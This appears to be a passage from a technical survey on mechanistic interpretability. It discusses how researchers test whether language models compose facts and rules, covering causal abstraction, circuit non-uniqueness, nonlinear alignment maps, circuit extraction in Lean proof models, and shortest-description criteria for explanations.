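Language models often recall two facts correctly but fail to combine them, which researchers call the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it as the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong although it answers both single steps correctly. Over four tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested (1 billion parameters) to 39 percent in the largest (405 billion). The gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, though the two models may differ in other ways.

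A model with a gap may still have reusable parts. It may lack only the second copy of a fact, which the later layers need, judging by Johnston and colleagues' results.

Models may be more likely to skip the intermediate value, as the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 did with film directors, when a simple shortcut links the input to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector to a film's input embedding would give a vector that points to the director's year of birth in the output vocabulary. The better such a shortcut fitted a task, the less the intermediate value tended to appear (r² = 0.65), and the relation was about as strong in the other models they tested.

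A task that people describe in two steps may therefore be closer to a single step for the model. In 82 percent of individual questions, the signal for the intermediate value was either very weak or strong. A single graph for "two-step questions" would hide this difference, and a graph for one task might too, because some tasks contained both kinds of question.

Even if a model has both parts, they may interfere with each other. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, start from the fact that features in superposition overlap. If two concepts have similar directions, later layers may find it hard to tell them apart when both are active. For a set S of directions a_i that a question requires, they define compositional interference as

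CI = max over i of (1/|S|) · Σ_j |cos(a_i, a_j)|

For two directions, CI is lowest when they are at right angles and rises as they become more alike.

The first tests of this measure used small transformers that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Within a model, commands with more interference led to more errors, even among commands of the same length. In models trained on a greater variety of commands, the directions were closer to perpendicular.

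Lu and colleagues then used Khandelwal and Pavlick's two-step questions with Llama 3.2, which also has 3 billion parameters. They recorded one vector for each single-step question, such as who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, and calculated the interference between the two. This predicted which combined questions the model would get wrong, although they had not yet run the model on those questions. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. (Grouping averages out much of the variation between single questions, so the measure predicts individual errors less well than this figure suggests.)

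The raw angles mostly reflected the type of question, so the researchers had to subtract the average vector of each type first. The result is also only a correlation, since pairs of facts with similar vectors may be hard to combine for some other reason. A direct test would be to move the two directions apart inside the model and check whether it then answers correctly.

If interference does cause the errors, a wrong answer is weak evidence against composition. A model whose graph contains the right nodes and edges could still fail on some pairs of facts because their signals overlap.

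### Telling absent structure from missed structure

Failing to decode an intermediate value doesn't show that it is absent. The model that applied new rules to colours used the rule in the form of positions, but linear classifiers could not tell from its activations which function the prompt used. A researcher looking for a node for S would have found none and might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the rule.

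Interventions are better evidence, especially if they work on inputs that weren't used to find them. Suppose a researcher uses Dallas, Houston and Oakland to find the part of the activations that distinguishes Texas from California. If swapping that part also changes the answers for Waco and Fresno, and for questions about governors as well as capitals, the model very probably has a shared representation of the state, since we wouldn't expect this if it used a separate lookup table for each city.

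If the exchange fails, the researcher may have assumed the wrong variable. When Chang and colleagues studied the model in which a token mattered twice, its vectors seemed to have no structure when sorted by b, but showed clear structure when sorted by b and the second token. Backup routes can also make an intervention look weaker than it should. Exchanging positions in the colour task redirected the output head almost as planned, but the other heads kept most of the answers correct.

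Success on new combinations can rule out a complete lookup table, but Kumon and Yanaka's subnetwork shows that this success can come partly from shortcuts. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may have been trained on too few shared contexts, lack a second copy of a fact, or have the right parts but be disrupted by interference.

Researchers can also test the method on a model that has only memorised its answers. They could create one by training the same architecture on the same questions with randomly assigned answers, so that computing intermediate values would not help. If the method finds as many shared nodes in this model as in the original, those nodes are artefacts of the method. Hewitt and Liang's random labels serve the same purpose for probes. Johnston and colleagues' small models that got stuck memorising would also be suitable, because they give correct answers and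 differ only in mechanism.

The opposite control is to test the method on a network known to be compositional. Before studying their trained model, Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs for four of the string operations and compiled them into the weights of transformers. Their method recovered every neuron of these circuits. If it had failed, finding no shared parts in the trained model would have been weak evidence that there were none. But a compiled network is probably much tidier than a trained one, so a method can pass this test and still miss the same structure when training has spread it over many overlapping parts.

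## Whether the evidence singles out one graph

Two different graphs may both pass every intervention a researcher tries. If they differ in their intermediate steps, the researcher cannot tell from those interventions which steps the network takes. How often this happens depends on what counts as passing, so we first need an exact definition of when a graph fits a network.

### Swapping a variable in the graph and in the network

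*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) proposes such a definition as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A graph is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable's value in the graph and changing its counterpart in the network have matching effects. Replacing Texas with California is one such change.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the version that researchers typically use in practice. An alignment map φ rewrites a layer's activations h in new coordinates without losing information, so one can always go back with φ⁻¹. Each variable in the graph gets its own block of these coordinates. Testing a variable V takes two inputs, a base b and a source s:

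1. Run the graph on b, but set V to the value it has on s.
2. Run the network on s, compute φ(h(s)) and save V's block.
3. Run the network on b, put the saved block into φ(h(b)), convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and finish the run.

The graph fits if the outputs agree for every b and s:

graph(b, with V from s) = network(b, with V's block from s)

They must also agree when researchers swap several variables at once, each from its own source. In practice, researchers train φ to produce as many matches as possible, then report the share of matches on new inputs as the interchange intervention accuracy.

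Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The graph has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for the right pair. In the base input, A A B C, only the left pair matches, and in the source input, D E F F, only the right pair does, so the answer to each is "no". Giving the left variable its value from the source leaves no matching pair, so the graph's answer for the base changes to "yes". If the network's answer also changes to "yes" under the same intervention, it cannot simply have been copied from the source.

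A simpler graph has only the left variable and does everything else in one step. Any network that fits the graph with two variables also fits this one, because the simpler graph imposes fewer conditions. The two graphs don't conflict, since the simpler one only leaves out the other variable.

### Counting the graphs that fit a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations, meaning ones that give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. To list every candidate, they trained tiny attention-free networks to compute logic gates. XOR, for example, outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps.

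Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each of these circuits could represent. A neuron can often represent more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as a 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.7. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign gates to a circuit's neurons, giving 45,543 labelled circuits in total.

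Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each algorithm's variables did. Both algorithms fit the network perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto groups of neurons.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The true numbers of circuits are higher because the search left out the largest ones.

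Some of this ambiguity comes from how Méloux and colleagues tested and counted explanations. They ran each subnetwork with everything else removed, and a stricter test such as adversarial ablation might have rejected many of the 85. If a network contains two copies of the same gate, they count two incompatible explanations, although both copies exist. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), which do little to narrow down the explanations. Training one network to compute several gates reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

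Méloux and colleagues also found this problem in a bigger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects large models to be free of the problem has to show why.

Someone who only wants to control a network's output may not need a unique explanation, because any graph that correctly predicts the effects of a change is enough. Uniqueness matters much more for deciding whether a network is compositional. If thousands of graphs fit the evidence, some may have parts that recur across tasks while others don't, and a researcher who prefers shared parts could find them in a network that doesn't rely on them.

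There is also evidence from language models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, by Sheng and Fu, cites work by Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin and colleagues (2026) that searched for different circuits by penalising overlap between them. The search found structurally distinct circuits that each preserved the model's behaviour on the same task. These aren't necessarily rival explanations, because a model with several routes to an answer, such as GPT-2 small with its backup name movers, could have a faithful circuit for each route. But it would be a mistake to present one of those circuits as the whole mechanism.

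### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Méloux and colleagues used simple maps, which sort the activations of a few neurons into zeros and ones. Sutter and colleagues instead allowed φ to be any invertible function, and proved that any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- One can number all the possible inputs, as is the case for texts.
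- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the graph's variables in the right order.

Under the second condition, the network's input can always be identified from its activations. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the value of any variable in the graph, even if the network never computes it. Under the third condition, the map can always produce activations after a swap that make the remaining layers give the output the graph requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only passes on the result. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable and prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.

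They tested this on a small network trained on the task with two pairs. When φ was linear, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables for the two pairs are easiest to find in the earlier layers. When φ was a neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The nonlinear φ even reached more than 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights.

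The result was more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues fitted a graph for the indirect-object task to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The graph has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was 100 percent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover models with random weights or the early stages of training.

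The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher can find it. Another algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, because the network's activations seem to contain the first item.

The proof does not apply if only linear maps are allowed, and in the Pythia experiments such maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't, including the work on numbers arranged along a helix. If we allow nonlinear maps to cover such cases, we have no principled limit on how complex they may be.

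Research on probes had the same difficulty, and Hewitt and Liang's random labels were one way to detect it. A comparable check for alignment maps is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that succeeds, a successful fit on the trained network is no evidence of what training produced.

Most graphs in the earlier sections treat features as directions, so they already accept the linear restriction, and the proof does not make them meaningless. But the restriction doesn't make the explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found their conflicting explanations with maps much simpler than a neural network. The same paper recounts a dispute over another way swaps can mislead. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate pathways that are dormant in a normal run, and Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts the model's behaviour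 and helps to control it.

### Circuits for single and combined proof rules

Sheng and Fu studied how much a circuit depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated. They trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Four tasks each require a single rule. For example, to prove "p and q", the model must combine a proof of p with a proof of q. Five other tasks require a combination of rules. To prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the model must choose the left side of the "or" and prove the "and" inside it. The examples use different names and include irrelevant premises, but the rules stay the same.

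The main models have 8 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 416 million parameters. Some are ordinary (dense) transformers, and in others between 25 and 90 percent of the weights are zero. For each task, Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit:

- The core circuit consists of MLP neurons and attention outputs that still produce the right step when the other neurons and attention outputs are ablated.
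- The extended support graph is found in a similar way but also includes the parts through which heads and MLPs read, route and write information.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks all these parts and keeps the fewest that hold the prediction loss below a chosen limit.

Even the core circuits were large. In models trained on more varied examples, they contained between 51 and 78 percent of the available nodes on average. A graph of that size can support claims about which parts matter for which task, but it is too large for anyone to read as an explanation.

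Whether a training method produces a more compact mechanism also depends on which kind of circuit one measures. Sheng and Fu compared models first trained on only single rules, only combinations, or single rules followed by combinations. All the models then received reinforcement learning on combined proofs. The models whose initial training included both had the smallest core circuits, but their pruning graphs were the largest when the permitted loss was lowest and the second largest of the three when it was higher.

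Sheng and Fu then tested whether a dense model and a model with 75 percent of its weights set to zero use the same heads. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit. On proofs that both models solved, the lists overlapped by 0.666 on average by the measure that Mondorf and colleagues also used, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

This agreement came almost entirely from a rule for breaking ties. Many heads had the same score, and the program filled the list with tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to choose heads with the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell to 0.028. Ranking heads by how much ablating each one affected the model gave an overlap of 0.00585, or one shared head across all nine tasks. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 by chance.

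Low overlap between two separately trained models is unsurprising, because training doesn't require head 5 in one model to do the same job as head 5 in the other. Extracting the circuit from the same model twice is a better test of whether the evidence singles out one graph. In that test, the most important groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. This was about 0.17 above chance in the dense model, but in the sparse model chance alone gave 0.75 to 0.77. The two extractions' rankings of the connections agreed much better than chance in both models. Repeated extraction is therefore fairly stable, but the raw overlap overstates its stability.

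### What the combined proofs need

The rules of the Lean tasks are known, so one can check whether the circuit for a combination consists of the circuits for its parts. Sheng and Fu call a node a bridge node if it belongs to the core circuit for a combined task but to none of the core circuits for the single rules in it. They replaced the activations of all bridge nodes with average values in one of the sparse models. The table gives the percentage of proofs for which the model still predicted the whole step correctly:

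| Goal of the combined proof | Bridge nodes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 3,726 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| (p or q) and r | 3,080 | 99.5 | 94.0 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 20,415 | 99.0 | 46.0 |
| (p and q) and r | 6,675 | 99.5 | 40.5 |
| (p or q) or r | 20,509 | 97.5 | 29.5 |

On the single rules, accuracy stayed at 99.5 percent or higher, as expected if the model reused its parts for the single rules and needed additional parts to combine them. To check that the result did not depend only on how many nodes were ablated, Sheng and Fu also ablated equally large samples of bridge nodes and other nodes. For the last task in the table, ablating 5,010 bridge nodes lowered accuracy to between 84 and 92 percent. Ablating the same number of other nodes lowered it to zero on both the combined proofs and the single rules. This suggests that the bridge nodes matter specifically for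 combining rules, although the other nodes are more important overall.

The pattern was less clear in the other three models. In the dense model after reinforcement learning, ablating 54,391 bridge nodes for the last task had no effect, although the model solved only 30 percent of these proofs before the ablation. In the other two models, which had no reinforcement learning, ablating the bridge nodes for "(p and q) and r" reduced accuracy from 99.5 percent to zero and left the single rules intact, but most of the other tasks were much less affected.

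A further experiment kept only the nodes from the single-rule circuits. In the sparse models, this preserved 92 percent of the correct predictions on combined proofs. Keeping nodes from the circuits for the wrong rules instead preserved 72 percent, and keeping random nodes preserved 33 percent. The single-rule circuits therefore seem to share a lot that concerns the format of the proofs rather than any particular rule. The 92 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the losses in the table, though it is an average over three models and the table covers only one.

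Sheng and Fu also found that models with a larger share of bridge nodes gained more from reinforcement learning. Two groups of models had practised both single rules and combinations, and differed in how varied their training examples were. One group improved by 25 percentage points on combined proofs, and bridge nodes made up 34 percent of its core circuits. The other improved by 31 points, with a share of 16 percent. In the remaining models, the share was at most 5 percent. Between the first two groups, however, the larger gain came with the smaller share, and Sheng and Fu treat the relation as a pattern across training conditions without estimating its size.

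Models like those in the table did not show a general ability to combine rules. They solved 96 percent of proofs like those in training, but only 0.4 percent of proofs that combined rules more deeply. Putting the goal before the premises reduced accuracy to 3 percent. The bridge nodes may therefore handle only the combinations and formats that appeared in training.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted it, how they broke ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance. Others can then tell whether two studies reached different conclusions about the network or only used different procedures.

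### Networks with a known graph

Researchers can also test a method on networks whose graph they know in advance, as Mondorf and colleagues did with their compiled transformers. Sheng and Fu mention Tracr, InterpBench and MIB among the benchmarks that make such tests easier. Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues (2023), compiles a program into a transformer's weights. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), provides transformers trained so that their internal steps follow a given graph. With both Tracr and InterpBench, researchers can count how many of the right nodes and edges a method finds, which is impossible for an ordinary model.

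A good result shows that the method can find a graph of this kind, but not that it would reject a wrong one. Suppose somebody builds a network that computes XOR as "a or b, but not both", and a method returns exactly this graph. The method gets a perfect score even if "a without b, or b without a" satisfies its criterion equally well and it returned the right graph only because it tried that one first. A tie-breaking rule could produce the right answer by luck, as it did with the heads in the Lean models. A better score would also count the other graphs that the method rates just as highly.

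These tests are also easier because the person who builds the network decides what its variables are, so researchers know what to look for. In a trained language model, the variables are unknown.

### Preferring the shortest description

If several graphs pass the same tests, choosing between them requires another criterion. Gauderis and colleagues propose taking the shortest description among those that are faithful enough. They build on work by Tull and colleagues (2024), which treats a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the function each box computes.

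A box can be explained by its place in the diagram, for instance as "the step from city to state". It can also be explained by what it computes, which we can see by giving it "Dallas" and getting back "Texas". Gauderis and colleagues require the two explanations to agree for every box. This rules out labels that don't match the function, but it still allows uninformative ones such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any box.

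They therefore also require that someone could rebuild each box from its explanation. If f is the function in the box and f* is the one rebuilt from the explanation, then

d(f, f*) ≤ ε for every box

where d measures how different the two functions are and ε is the tolerance. The researcher chooses d, including the inputs that it covers. If these include interventions, the explanation also has to predict their effects. When ε is zero, getting every box right guarantees that the whole model is right. With a larger tolerance it does not, because small errors can accumulate from layer to layer, as they do when transcoders replace a model's MLPs.

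Among the explanations that meet this requirement, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the smallest total length:

length = wiring + functions in the boxes + cost of interpreting these functions

They illustrate the first two terms with a small classifier that has 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter costs 8 bits, and each box or wire costs 16 bits:

| Structure | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Length in bits |
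|---|---|---|---|
| A single matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour share a step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The description that separates the two tasks is the shortest and also the easiest to understand. This ranking depends on how many bits are counted for each box or wire, although Gauderis and colleagues write that the exact values matter less than the ranking. At 100 bits each, the single matrix, which shows no internal structure, would be the shortest at 2,348 bits, followed by the separated tasks at 2,500 and the shared step at 2,664. The choice of value therefore influences how much structure the preferred graph has. Separating the tasks is still shorter than sharing a step at any value, because it needs fewer boxes and wires and fewer parameters.

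The third term is even harder to specify, because it depends on who reads the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues leave it subjective and suggest a code that gives short descriptions to parts that people tend to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that if the code ranks models in the same order as human readers would, shortening the first two terms never makes the explanation longer overall. But someone would first have to establish that order, which may differ between readers.

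Including the description of the alignment map in an explanation's total length could help with the dilemma about nonlinear maps. An eight-layer map would need a long description, so an algorithm that fits a network only through such a map would probably score worse than one that fits through a linear map. Nonlinear maps would still be allowed, but they would have to shorten the rest of the explanation by more than their own descriptions add.

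If a description only has to match a network's outputs, its shortness is still no evidence of what the network does. A lookup table from cities to answers has fewer entries than the two-step mechanism when there is one question about the states, but many more when there are ten. If length is roughly proportional to the number of entries, the shorter description is the table in the first case and the two-step mechanism in the second, regardless of which one the network learned.

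Requiring every box to match prevents this as long as the boxes are parts of the original network. But Gauderis and colleagues let the diagram itself change to find better boxes, and in practice they then require only that the model's overall behaviour stay nearly the same. In their classification of existing methods, a transcoder has to match the layer it replaces, while an attribution graph only has to match the model as a whole, so individual parts of the original may correspond to nothing in the graph.

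Gauderis and colleagues' only calculation is the one for the small classifier, and they have not applied their framework to a language model. They hope tensor networks, which represent a model as a web of multiplied arrays, will make faithfulness and length easy enough to calculate that a computer can search for the best diagram.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity will be enough, because it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their XOR network would be a good test of the proposal. One could decide in advance how many bits it takes to describe each part of a circuit, calculate the length of each of the 45,543 labelled circuits, and count how many tie for the shortest or come within a few bits of it.
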